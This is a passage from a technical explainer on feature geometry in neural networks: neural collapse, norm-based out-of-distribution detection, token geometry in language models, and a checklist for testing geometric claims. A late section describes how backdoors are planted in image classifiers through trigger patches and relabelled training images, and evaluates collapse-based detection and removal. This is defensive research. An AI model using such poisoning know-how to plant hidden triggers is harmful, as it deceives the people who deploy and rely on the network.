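Ray argues that center loss squeezes the classes together and distorts the shape of the clusters. The detector relied on that shape because it used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from a class mean relative to the scatter in each direction. It first scaled every feature vector to length 1, so a uniform shrinking of the feature space can't explain the loss in performance, and the result doesn't show whether norms are useful.

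The evidence is limited because the difference is only about one percentage point, for one architecture and one familiar dataset. The detector also included a small network trained on 5,000 of the house numbers, so one of the three unfamiliar sets was not entirely unfamiliar. Both versions included this network, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing them with other methods.

Ray's result is compatible with Liu and Qin's. Liu and Qin's detector works better when familiar images gather around the class weights more than unfamiliar ones do. A clustering penalty can tighten the familiar clusters and still make detection harder if it also removes the feature differences that distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Measuring only the spread of familiar images would miss this, so a test of any clustering penalty should also measure the distances from unfamiliar images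 to the class means.

### When a normal norm is misleading

The most difficult failure is *feature overlap*, where an unfamiliar image gets nearly the same feature vector as a familiar one. No score computed from the feature vector can then separate the two. Pearce and colleagues estimated how often this happens by training ResNet18 networks on each of five image datasets and testing them on the other four. A softmax-based uncertainty score averaged an AUROC of 88.4%, 11.6 points short of perfect.

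They attribute 4.2 of these points to the softmax function, which can give high confidence to feature vectors outside the training clusters. A model of the density of training features recovered those points. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, assuming the density model was accurate. The estimated overlap was far larger for the network trained on CIFAR-100 (17.5 points) than for the one trained on handwritten digits (0.5 points).

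Overlap almost disappeared in networks trained first on ImageNet and then on a smaller task, such as classifying satellite images or flowers, and the density model reached an AUROC of nearly 100%. Pretraining may have preserved more detail in the features, but these experiments also used a different architecture and different datasets, so the improvement may not come from pretraining alone.

Unseen classes that resemble known ones are a related problem, because their feature vectors can lie between the directions of known classes (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025, *BootOOD*). *BootOOD* therefore mixes feature vectors from different classes during training and teaches an extra part of the network to treat the mixtures as short. In a perfect simplex arrangement of ten classes, the midpoint between two centred class means is a third shorter than either mean and 48° from both, so length and direction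 would both reveal it. Real networks may instead place the vectors of an unseen class, such as foxes, directly among those of a known class, such as dogs.

A familiar image can also be damaged without its norm changing much, as the noisy images of Tian and colleagues show. Their split made the norm more sensitive to damage, but the norm still didn't always follow accuracy. For one network, the average image-specific norm fell from 0.73 on clean images to 0.28 under Gaussian noise, where accuracy was only 47%. But pixelated images had a higher norm than slightly warped images (0.50 versus 0.42), even though their accuracy was lower (76% versus 85%).

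Changing an image's brightness or contrast can change the norm of its feature vector. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input value doubles the feature vector and leaves its direction unchanged. Doubling the input values of an unfamiliar image with half the usual norm would therefore give it the usual norm and make the classifier more confident. Pearce and colleagues note that the limited range of pixel values prevents extreme magnification, but a dim image can still be brightened within that range. Comparing the feature norm before and after adjusting the image to a standard brightness can reveal this problem.

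Adversarial images can mislead both measures. Chen and colleagues tracked one image as an attack moved it from its correct class to another. Its feature vector first became shorter, then turned away from the correct class weight. Stopping the attack early may leave a suspiciously short vector, but if the attack continues into the other class, the vector can regain its length and form a small angle with the wrong class weight. AVH then rates the image as hard, although a person sees no difference from the original.

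## Applying the measures to language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are *tokens*, the words and word pieces in its vocabulary. At each position in a text, the network turns the preceding tokens, called the *context*, into a feature vector, and the final layer scores every token with a dot product, often without biases. Softmax and cross-entropy work as they do for images, and the correct class is the token that comes next. A token's class mean is the average feature vector of the contexts that precede it. For example, the mean for "mat" averages over "the cat sat on the", "she rolled out her yoga" and every other context that precedes it.

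Language models are trained with the same cross-entropy loss as classifiers, but *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) points out that they break all four conditions under which researchers normally expect neural collapse.

| Condition for neural collapse | Language models |
|---|---|
| At most one more class than feature coordinates | GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, far more than they have coordinates |
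| Equally many examples per class | A few tokens are very common and most are rare |
| One correct label per input | Many contexts have several valid continuations |
| Training continues towards zero loss | Training usually ends after a few passes through the data at most |

Crowding and unequal class sizes distort the simplex arrangement, as described earlier. Ambiguous contexts cause a separate problem because they change which logits are best, even for a network with unlimited coordinates and training time. For example, in TinyStories, a collection of children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and only about three quarters of those continue with a comma.

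### When two continuations are right

Suppose that after some context, token A comes next 70% of the time and token B 30%. If x is A's logit minus B's, the expected loss is

0.7 log(1 + e^−x) + 0.3 log(1 + e^x)

The slope of this loss is the predicted probability of A minus 0.7, so the minimum is at x = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, where the network gives A 70%. The loss there is 0.61, the lowest any network can reach on this context. At x = 5, where A gets 99%, the loss is 1.51, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving both tokens 50%. The blurry photo in the first section worked the same way, but such cases are much more common in text.

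An ambiguous context should therefore not be at either token's mean. Suppose a second context always leads to A and has a logit difference of 10, a third always leads to B and has a difference of −10, and all three contexts occur 1,000 times each. The ambiguous context has a difference of 0.85. Its feature vector is the same every time, but it counts towards A's mean 700 times and towards B's 300 times. The mean difference is then 6.2 for A and −7.5 for B. The standard deviation around A's mean is 4.5, even though the prediction for the ambiguous context is the best possible. Moving that context to 6.2 would triple its loss.

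*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia et al., 2024) derives the general rule from the unconstrained features model, with at least as many coordinates as tokens and a weight penalty that shrinks to zero. For any two tokens that occur after a context, which are called valid here, the logit difference approaches the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. For tokens that never occur there, the loss keeps falling as their logits decrease relative to those of the valid tokens, so no finite gap minimizes it. The feature vector therefore has a finite part, which sets the probabilities among the valid tokens, and a growing part, which separates valid tokens from the rest. The growing part depends only on which tokens are valid, so the feature vectors of contexts with the same set of next tokens end up pointing in the same direction.

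The three class weights spaced 120° apart illustrate this. One context leads to A 70% of the time and to B 30%, another has these frequencies reversed, and neither ever leads to C. When the growing part has length 4, the two feature vectors are 14° apart. When it has length 40, they are only 1.4° apart, but the logit of A minus the logit of B is still 0.85 for the first context and −0.85 for the second. Two contexts can therefore have a high cosine even when they differ in which valid token is more likely.

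### Measuring collapse in small language models

Wu and Papyan tested how far language models move towards collapse despite these obstacles. They trained transformers on TinyStories, which contains 29,233 different tokens and about 470 million training examples. The 30 architectures combined six widths (64 to 1,024 feature coordinates) with five depths (1 to 12 layers), and had between 3.4 million and 205 million parameters. Training ran for 1, 3 or 10 passes through the data, with weak or strong weight decay. They adapted the usual measures as follows:

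- *Spread* is the normalised variance of two tokens, divided once more by the squared distance between their means. The extra division gives more weight to pairs that are hard to tell apart.
- *Equal lengths* and *equal angles* are the coefficients of variation of the logarithms of the class means' lengths and of the pairwise cosines.
- *Evenness on the sphere* replaces the simplex arrangement, which is impossible here. It scales the centred class means to length 1 and measures how much the logarithms of the distances between them vary.
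- *Alignment* is the cosine between a token's weight and its centred class mean. Wu and Papyan report both its average and its variation across tokens.
- *Agreement* is the share of validation tokens for which the final layer and the nearest class mean give the same prediction.

To separate collapse from model size, they also compared 21 two-layer models of width 768 that differed only in the random order of the training data. The table shows how each measure changed with scale and how much of the variation in validation loss it accounted for among these models.

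| Measure | Change with larger models and longer training | R² at fixed scale | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Fell strongly | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths | Improved | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles | Average cosine fell, variation rose | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Evenness on the sphere | Improved | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment, average | No consistent trend | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Alignment, variation | Fell | 0.00 | 0.98 |
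| Agreement | Mostly rose | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Increasing width reduced the spread more than increasing depth did, and strong weight decay strengthened most collapse properties. Across model sizes, lower spread, greater evenness and higher agreement all correlated with lower validation loss.

The trend in spread is hard to interpret because the extra division makes the measure depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying all feature vectors by 10 lowers the measure a hundredfold. Transformers of this type usually normalise their final features so that the squared length grows in proportion to the width. Going from 64 to 1,024 coordinates would then lower the measure 16-fold with no change in the shape of the clusters. The rise in the variation of the angles is also hard to interpret. The average cosine fell to about 0.001, and dividing a standard deviation by such a small average can produce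 a large number even when the angles are fairly uniform.

The comparison at fixed scale avoids most of this problem. With seven tests, a strict correction for multiple testing requires a p-value below about 0.007, and only evenness, average alignment and agreement meet that threshold. Wu and Papyan suggest that collapse may contribute to generalisation, but a favourable data order could also have improved both. They caution that the result may not carry over to larger models, because the 21 models were small and had only one pass of training with weak weight decay.

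### Spread as stored context

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, avoids the problem of scale by splitting the total variance into shares. The preprint covers 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and takes its main measurements one layer before the last. Abrahao clustered the tokens into ten categories by their class means. The three shares are the variance between contexts of the same token, between tokens of the same category, and between categories.

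Differences between contexts of the same token made up 79% to 91% of the variance in 13 of the models, and this share did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where the share was 69% and the category means lay almost on one line. These models are therefore not close to collapse, and the trend that Wu and Papyan found on simple stories may not extend to them.

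Abrahao argues that this spread is where the model stores context, and proves a lower limit for the case of two tokens. Let q be the probability of A, given that the next token is A or B, and let q̄ be its average over contexts. If I is the information that the context provides about the choice, measured with natural logarithms, then

variance of the logit difference ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I

For example, suppose A has a probability of 90% and B 10% in half the contexts, and the probabilities are reversed in the other half. The information is 0.37, so the variance must be at least 1.47; its value is 4.83. Because the token weights have limited length, the feature vectors must spread out too. Their spread could be zero only if the context did not affect the choice between A and B.

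In four of the models, token means were more widely spaced in categories where the choice of token depended more on context. The rank correlation was between 0.58 and 0.85 wherever there were more than ten categories. One model's information estimates also predicted the spacing in another model, which makes it less likely that the correlation only reflects one network's geometry. The total spread within a category had no such relationship with context dependence, so a large total alone does not identify the tokens that depend most on context.

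### How shared contexts bring tokens together

The theory of next-token frequencies also suggests why related words get similar vectors. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, start from a table with one row per token and one column per context. An entry is 1 if the token ever comes after that context in the training text, and 0 otherwise. Here is a small example with contexts of the form "an organism that moves is a":

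| Token | moves | has lungs | has gills | has leaves | grows on a tree | grows from a bulb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trout | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tulip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting each column's average and then applying a *singular value decomposition* splits the table into independent patterns. Each pattern assigns a number to every token and every context, and its *singular value* measures its strength. In this example, the strongest pattern separates animals from plants, with a singular value of 1.73. Two weaker patterns, each with a singular value of 1, separate dog from trout and apple from tulip. The theory predicts that training moves the token weights and feature vectors towards these numbers, each multiplied by the square root of its pattern's singular value, up to a rotation and an overall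 scale.

The predicted cosine is −0.07 between dog and trout but −0.46 between dog and apple. The average over all pairs is −0.33, as centring requires. If we delete the two shared contexts, "moves" and "has leaves", all singular values become 1 and every cosine becomes −0.33, which is the simplex arrangement. In this account, tokens become similar only because they share contexts. The centred table approximates what training produces, but the theory proves this only for symmetric cases.

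Stronger patterns should also appear earlier in training. With squared loss and small starting values, the time a pattern takes to appear is inversely proportional to its singular value, so the animal–plant distinction would take 58% as long as the finer ones. There is no such proof for cross-entropy, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the same order in a two-layer transformer. The model separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned finer groups, such as organisms that live in water, between passes 40 and 200.

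On larger samples of text, single patterns usually had no clear meaning, but combining the signs of the five to seven strongest patterns produced recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also found meaningful groups in GPT-2, but they decomposed its token weights directly because computing the full table would have taken too much processing. This confirms that the weights contain such groups, but not that the groups come from the table. The theory also assumes at least as many coordinates as tokens, but GPT-2 has fewer. Zhao and Thrampoulidis hypothesise that narrower models keep the strongest patterns.

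### Structure that appears and then fades

Long contexts almost never occur twice, so most of them have only one observed next token. That is like deleting the shared columns from the table, so the theory predicts no similarity between related tokens. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tests whether such similarity can arise anyway.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis's simplest artificial language has two colours and four shapes, which combine into eight labels. Each of the 800 examples contains a unique number, a variant of the colour and a variant of the shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle", and has one fixed label. The loss treats "red circle" and "red square" as unrelated classes. They trained transformers for 10,000 passes and compared the dot products between all feature vectors with two ideal patterns, one in which similarity is the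 number of shared attributes and one in which only examples with the same label are similar.

By pass 30, the features of the largest model closely matched the pattern of shared attributes, and in some models the correlation was near 1. That match later weakened while the match with the label pattern grew. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so having too few coordinates does not explain the early structure.

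The size of the decline is easy to misread because the two ideal patterns overlap. Examples with the same label also share both attributes, so the patterns have a correlation of 0.71 in this language, and even complete collapse would leave that much correlation with the attribute pattern. A check restricted to pairs with different labels, which removes the overlap, showed the same rise and fall.

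Two more complex languages gave similar results. One used sentence templates with unequal word frequencies, and the other used nested phrases in which syntax determined the relevant word. In the nested language, the structure peaked later, and narrow models kept more of it to the end.

A possible explanation for the early structure comes from a much simpler model, which adds up one vector per input token and scales the sum to length 1. Two red examples with the same colour variant share a token vector, so a training step on one also moves the other. *Structure Before Collapse* proves that, under certain starting conditions, the first step favours the attribute pattern, even though the simplex arrangement has the lowest loss.

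Real language models follow only part of this course. In the Pythia models, Abrahao found that the share of variance between categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first 512 training steps, then fell to about 6%. In four of the six sizes, it later rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In OLMo-2-1B, a model from another family, the share fell from 20% to 8%, then rose to 11%. The experiments with artificial languages repeated the same examples thousands of times, whereas pretraining mostly uses fresh text. Short contexts in pretraining text also still have shared continuations. Either difference could preserve structure that faded in the experiments.

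### Reading these measurements in a large model

An analyst with access to a model's weights and activations can calculate the logit gap between two tokens exactly, since it equals the logarithm of their probability ratio. Whether a small gap is a problem depends on the context. After the 70/30 context, even a perfect model has a negative logit margin 30% of the time, so a table of margins by token mixes valid alternatives with mistakes. For contexts that recur often, such as "Once upon a time", the analyst can compare the gap with how often each token actually follows in the text.

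The nearest neighbours of a token's weight or class mean suggest which tokens the model treats as similar. The average cosine is no more informative for tokens than for images. Abrahao withdrew an earlier claim that token categories form a simplex arrangement because it relied on this average. Measuring several layers also helps, since *Structure Before Collapse* found that attribute structure can remain visible in earlier layers when labels dominate the last one.

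These studies cover pretrained models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They also leave out later training stages, such as reinforcement learning, which can reward a whole answer. After such training, the best logit gap need not match the frequencies in any text.

Even a perfect account of next-token prediction describes only one step of an answer. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 is 418 (it is 408) and then correctly halves 418 to get 209. The logit gaps can be large at every token after the mistake, because each feature vector comes from a context that already contains 418. Elsewhere in the answer, a tiny gap between "so" and "therefore" may not affect the result. Averaging margins over the tokens would mix these cases, so a high average would not show that the reasoning is correct.

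## Testing whether the geometry explains behaviour

To explain a network's behaviour, a geometric measure has to predict that behaviour in new networks, and predict it better than simpler measures do. It should take a different value in a network that has learned nothing useful, and changing it should change the behaviour.

### Name the behaviour first

With enough measures to choose from, one will fit by luck. Suppose a researcher computes 20 measures on 30 networks, and all 20 are unrelated to accuracy and to one another. The best one will still typically have a correlation of about 0.4 or −0.4 with accuracy. On 30 new networks, that correlation will probably disappear.

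The behaviour also has to be fixed in advance. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed image networks pictures of 1 to 30 black and white dots to study how the networks represent the number of dots and the share that are white. They fitted linear classifiers, called *decoders*, to the activations. One task was to pick which of two pictures has the larger share of white dots. In some pairs, that picture has fewer white dots, so choosing by number gives the wrong answer.

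Across most networks, decoding was better when the activations for different combinations of number and share had less *overlap*, on a scale from 0 (separate) to 1 (identical). The exception was an AlexNet trained on pictures of random noise, which had an overlap of 0.56 and scored 72.5% on the conflict pairs, while one trained on ImageNet had an overlap of 0.08 and scored 60.6%. On the pairs without conflict, the noise network scored 52.3% and the ImageNet network 78.9%. A researcher who chose the test pairs after seeing these scores could have reported either that the network with less overlap did better or that it did worse.

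*CÆNL* is a better example to follow. It chose the settings of the clustering penalty in one set of runs, confirmed them with ten training runs, and then used them unchanged on a second architecture, ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 gained 1.8 percentage points, about as much as the ResNet-50.

### Compare with accuracy, loss and confidence

Accuracy, loss and confidence can be computed in one pass through the data, so a geometric measure needs to add information that they don't provide. In an illustrative case, a geometric measure has a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across a set of networks. It also has a correlation of 0.85 with test loss (sign reversed so that higher is better), which itself has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy.

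The *partial correlation* is what remains between the measure and accuracy after removing from each the part that a straight-line fit on the loss predicts:

(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.92) / √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.92²)) = 0.018 / 0.206 ≈ 0.09

The loss alone accounts for 84.6% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the measure raises this to 84.8%.

When variables are this closely related, small changes in their correlations can change the partial correlation a lot. If the measure's correlation with the loss were 0.80 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.27, and if it were 0.90, it would be −0.16. Distinguishing 0.09 from zero at the 5% level takes about 500 networks, so a partial correlation from a few dozen should be reported with a confidence interval.

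A result near zero shows that someone who already knows the loss gains almost nothing by measuring the geometry. It doesn't prove that the geometry has no effect. If tighter clusters lower the loss, and the lower loss raises accuracy, then controlling for the loss removes that effect.

The baseline should also need no more data than the measure. Test loss requires labelled test images, and anyone who has those can compute the accuracy directly. A measure computed from training images should therefore be compared with training loss, and a measure computed from unlabelled images should be compared with average confidence. Even a real improvement over the baseline can be small, as it is for the angular hardness score compared with confidence.

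The natural baseline for a method that adapts to the geometry is the same method without the adaptation. The controller in *CÆNL* strengthens or weakens the clustering penalty as the spread changes. A constant penalty, tuned separately, reached slightly higher average accuracy on both architectures. Although the penalty helped, there is no evidence that monitoring the spread added any benefit.

### Measure where there should be nothing to find

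*Untrained networks* show how much of a result comes from the architecture rather than from training. Cho and colleagues found that a decoder on an untrained AlexNet scored 84.5% on a basic test of which picture has more dots, against 85.4% after training on ImageNet. The untrained network also had a larger share of units that respond to particular numbers, 7.7% against 5.7%. Training did matter on the conflict pairs, where the untrained network was at chance.

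Shuffling the class assignments takes very little compute. The test keeps the feature vectors, repeatedly assigns the images to classes at random, and recomputes the measure each time. For random groups of n images, the normalised variance should be near (n − 1)/2. That is about 50 for groups of 100 but only 2 for groups of five, so a value of 2 from five images per class is no evidence of clustering.

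This control matters even more for angles. In many dimensions, random vectors have similar lengths and lie nearly at right angles, so the means of random groups form a rough simplex once centred on the overall mean. With ten groups and 200 effective dimensions, the cosines between them would scatter around −0.11 with a standard deviation of only about 0.07. Nearly equal angles are therefore weak evidence about the classes unless the within-class spread is also far below its shuffled value.

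Networks trained on random labels are the most informative control for neural collapse. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* reports an experiment that trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The training features still collapsed, and more strongly in wider networks. The labels have nothing to do with the images, so the networks can't have learned any general rule for predicting them, and accuracy on new images can only be at chance.

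The unconstrained features model predicts this result because it treats meaningful and random labels alike. A wider network also comes closer to the model's assumption that training can put each feature vector anywhere. Collapse on the training set therefore doesn't show that a network has learned something general, and the paper concludes that collapse can't fully explain generalisation. Hui and colleagues go further and call collapse primarily an optimisation phenomenon. Among networks trained on correct labels, more collapse might still go with better accuracy, but showing this would require separate evidence.

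Training on random labels can also damage features that have nothing to do with the labels. Decoders read the exact number of dots from an AlexNet trained on shuffled ImageNet labels only 4.9% of the time, compared with 21.4% for an untrained AlexNet and 29.2% for one trained on real labels.

### Keep the geometry and change something else

If the geometry explains test accuracy, networks with the same geometry should have similar test accuracy. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) tested this by changing which class sits at which corner of the arrangement, or by rotating the whole arrangement. These changes preserve lengths, angles between classes and margins, but test performance still varied widely among networks with 100% training accuracy.

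This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding in *A Geometric Analysis* that class weights fixed at arbitrary corners did about as well as trained ones. Both findings can be true if the choice of corners matters in some training setups and not in others. Where it does matter, none of the standard measures on training images can detect the effect.

### Change the loss

Changing the loss is a more direct intervention on geometry. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, replace each logit with the distance d between the feature vector and the class weight, and compute probabilities as

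p_j = d_j^−n / (d_1^−n + … + d_K^−n)

The loss is still the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The exponent n is a hyperparameter. With n = 2, distances of 1, 2 and 4 give probabilities of 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05, and doubling all the distances leaves these probabilities unchanged. The loss reaches zero when the feature vector equals its class weight, so the class weight becomes a kind of class centre. This gives training a finite target, whereas under cross-entropy the weights can keep growing.

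Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* that this invariance holds only if features and class weights are rescaled together. Suppose two class weights are at (2, 0) and (4, 0) and a feature vector is at (2, 0). Doubling the feature vector alone moves it from the first class's weight to the second's, which changes the label. In a linear layer without biases, lengthening a feature vector never changes the label.

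The claim that the resulting models are more interpretable rests on the share of variance in the first two principal components and on how closely pairs of related words, such as "jump" and "jumped", form parallelograms. The table compares networks trained with each loss.

| Test | Cross-entropy | Harmonic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 31: variance in two components, 20 runs | 35% to 63% | 100% in 14 runs, 51% to 61% in 6 |
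| Same remainder modulo 5?: variance in two components, 20 runs | 86% to 98% | 64% to 92% |
| Handwritten digits, test accuracy | 92.50% | 92.49% |
| ImageNet, validation accuracy | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| GPT-2, validation loss | 3.159 | 3.146 |
| GPT-2, sentiment decoder at layer 6 (F1 score) | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-2, grammar decoder at layer 6 (F1 score) | 78.2% | 77.1% |

The first two rows describe the vectors for the input numbers in simple fully connected networks. In the first row, harmonic loss usually gives a perfect circle. In the second, harmonic loss has the lower score, although Baek and colleagues judge its clusters to be cleaner. They may well be right, because five tight clusters in a perfect simplex spread their variance equally over four dimensions, so the first two components contain only half of it. A very orderly representation can therefore have a low score.

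Outside the small algorithmic tasks, behaviour hardly follows the geometry. With harmonic loss, GPT-2's word vectors formed better parallelograms on all twelve sets of word pairs, but its validation loss barely changed. The harmonic-loss run also used a peak learning rate ten times as high. Sentiment and grammar were no easier to decode at layer 6.

The small tasks provide more support. Without weight decay, the cross-entropy network often failed to generalise to new sums, while the harmonic network learned them quickly. With strong weight decay, the cross-entropy network also generalised, though later, and its circle still left much of the variance unexplained. A network can therefore get the right answers without a clean circle, and the harmonic loss's finite target could be causing both the faster learning and the cleaner circle.

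The larger problem is that the argument is circular. If "interpretable" means having few components and good parallelograms, a loss that improves these has only been shown to change the geometry. Baek and colleagues concede that interpretability is hard to measure when nobody knows the correct representation. Miller-Golub and colleagues extend the method to other distances and report that cosine distance gives the best balance of accuracy and energy use on images, but they too judge interpretability by principal components. For language models, they also treat spreading variance over more directions as an advantage, which usually lowers the share of variance in the first few components. An independent test would measure whether people given the harmonic representations can better predict the model's errors, or correct them with fewer side effects.

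### Edit the activations

A change of loss alters the whole network. Cho and colleagues instead edited the activations of twelve pretrained networks and left the images and the network weights alone. For each network they found the directions in which activations vary with the number of dots and those in which they vary with the share of white dots. They then made two kinds of edit:

- *Angle.* A smooth deformation changed the angle between the two sets of directions by up to 15° either way and left the overlap nearly the same.
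- *Spread.* Rescaling the scatter around the mean of each combination of number and share, by factors from 0.25 to 4, changed the overlap and left the means and the angle exactly the same.

After each edit, Cho and colleagues fitted new linear decoders and measured decoding accuracy and *ablation damage*, the rise in a decoder's error for one quantity when the directions of the other are removed. More spread lowered accuracy and increased the damage. A wider angle reduced the damage but had little effect on accuracy. Two networks can therefore have the same decoding accuracy even if the two quantities are much more entangled in one of them. They had only one trained copy of each architecture, so they present the averages as descriptive.

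Part of this result follows from the choice of decoder. A refitted decoder can undo any invertible linear map, so an edit that mostly tilts directions should hardly affect its accuracy. The damage also depends on the angle almost by definition. If each quantity varies along one line, removing one line removes half the variance along the other when they are 45° apart, and a quarter when they are 60° apart. The edit to the spread uses the true number and share for each test picture to pull activations towards the right mean, which is bound to make them easier to decode.

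A refitted decoder can show that the information is present in a form that a linear layer could use, but not that the network uses it. Testing that requires a decoder that stays fixed during the edit, and for a classifier the right one is its own last layer. In the earlier example, stretching the features raises the score from 5 to 32 if the class weight stays at (2, 3), but leaves it at 5 if the weight is adjusted to compensate. A researcher who refitted the decoder would therefore miss a large effect.

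A fixed decoder has the opposite weakness, because damage shows that this decoder relied on the removed directions, but another decoder might recover the same information from the remaining ones. Removing the same number of random directions, as Cho and colleagues did, shows how much damage any removal would cause. Large edits can also produce activations that no real image produces, and the last layer's response to them may be a poor guide to normal behaviour.

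### Shortcuts, rare inputs and earlier layers

A *shortcut* is a cue that correlates with the label in the data but isn't what the label means. Suppose 98% of chicken photos show a farmyard, in both the training and the test set, and no other photos do. A network that uses only the background gets 98% of the chickens right. Its chicken cluster is tight and its margins are large, even on held-out photos, because the shortcut works there too. Only photos that separate the animal from its usual background, such as chickens on a beach and dogs in a farmyard, can reveal the shortcut. If the dogs land in the chicken cluster, the network formed that cluster from the farmyard background.

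*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) offers a way to find suspicious cues. The method makes many small random changes to a trained network's weights that keep the overall loss low, and records each image's loss after each one. Two images whose losses rise and fall together presumably depend on the same parts of the network. For an Inception-v1 network, the resulting map of 10,000 ImageNet photos broadly followed the dictionary hierarchy of the classes, separating animals from objects and dogs from birds. The map for an untrained network had no such structure.

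The closest matches for single images often shared something other than the category. A fluffy coat matched fluffy animals, electronics matched other electronics on white backgrounds, and cluttered rooms matched each other. A map that looks sensible as a whole can therefore include links based on texture, colour or layout. The method identifies possible shortcuts, but testing them still requires changing the images.

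Any average can obscure rare inputs. In a class of 5,000 images with a total variance of 2, five images at a distance of 4 from the class mean contribute 5/5,000 × 16, or 0.016, to that variance. That is less than 1%, yet all five could be on the wrong side of a boundary. Even the lowest percentile won't reveal such inputs if they are absent from the measured images.

The final arrangement also doesn't show the computation in earlier layers. Adam and colleagues trained a transformer to perfect accuracy on addition and division modulo 97. Both tasks have the same 97 possible answers, so sorting inputs by answer doesn't show which calculation produced the answer. The loss kernel separated the two tasks almost completely, which suggests that the transformer uses different mechanisms for them, but Adam and colleagues had no independent account of those mechanisms to check this against.

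Robustness also depends on earlier layers. *CÆNL* constructs an example in which a classifier has good geometry on clean images but is vulnerable to small changes. The same vulnerability appeared in its experiments, where accuracy was close to zero under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with changes of at most 8 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel.

### Can geometry reveal a backdoor?

A *backdoor* makes a network give an attacker's chosen label whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a small coloured patch. The attacker usually plants it by adding the trigger to some training images and relabelling them as the target class. The network works normally on ordinary images, so test accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor. Backdoors are hard to analyse geometrically because they combine a shortcut with rare inputs.

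In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) expected backdoors to disturb neural collapse, because a rule that assigns every image with a patch to one class breaks the symmetry between classes. They compared clean and poisoned networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic signs. The percentages in the table are the share of images in each non-target class that the attacker moved to the target class.

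| Measure | CIFAR-100, clean | 1% | 5% | Traffic signs, clean | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class spread | 0.892 | 0.917 | 0.883 | 0.157 | 1.348 | 5.062 |
| Variation in the lengths of class weights | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.180 | 0.217 | 0.280 |
| Squared distance, weights to means | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.142 | 0.175 | 0.238 |
| Disagreement with nearest class mean | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.01% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 16.8% |

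Poisoning disturbs the geometry strongly on traffic signs but mostly weakly on CIFAR-100, where the spread at 5% poisoning is slightly below the clean value. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues found no clear difference in spread or in agreement with the nearest mean. The most regular sign of poisoning was in the lengths of the class weights, which became less equal as poisoning increased. On CIFAR-10, the target class consistently had a shorter weight and mean than the other classes.

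This sign is not a specific detector of poisoning. The variation in weight lengths is 0.180 in the clean traffic-sign network, more than three times that in the most heavily poisoned CIFAR-100 network. A threshold that flagged the poisoned network would also flag the clean one. Somebody checking a downloaded network normally has no clean version to compare it with. They also may not have the poisoned training images, which are included in the spread and the class means here.

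Other causes can produce similar signs. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that memorising wrongly labelled images also weakens neural collapse. (This is consistent with the random-label runs, since collapse can weaken and still occur, and very wide networks can memorise more freely.) Poisoning also changes class sizes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so moving 5% of the images from the other 99 classes adds about 2,475 to the target class, making it more than six times as large as any other. Clean networks with the same class sizes would be a useful further control, as would networks with the same number of relabelled images but no trigger.

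Gu and colleagues also used the geometry to remove backdoors. They replaced the last layer's weights with a random simplex arrangement, froze them, and retrained the earlier layers on a small set of clean images. The network kept its accuracy on ordinary images and stopped responding to the trigger. The method performed comparably to others on standard attacks against ResNets, and better on more sophisticated attacks and large transformers. The method is useful whether or not the geometry explains the backdoor. Testing whether the simplex arrangement contributed would require a comparison with random weights in some other arrangement, because discarding the old last layer and retraining on clean images could each weaken a backdoor.

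### A checklist for published claims

1. Did the researchers name the behaviour in advance and predict it on networks they hadn't used to choose the measure?
2. How much does the measure add to accuracy, loss or confidence computed from the same data?
3. What value does it take for untrained features, shuffled classes and networks trained on random labels?
4. Did the intervention change only the property in question, and does the outcome consist of more than another geometric measure?
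5. Did the network's own last layer stay fixed, or did a refitted decoder stand in for it?
6. Does the result hold for images in which the suspected shortcut and the label disagree?
7. Are there results for single classes, low percentiles and several random seeds?
8. Could class imbalance, label noise or the optimiser produce the same pattern?
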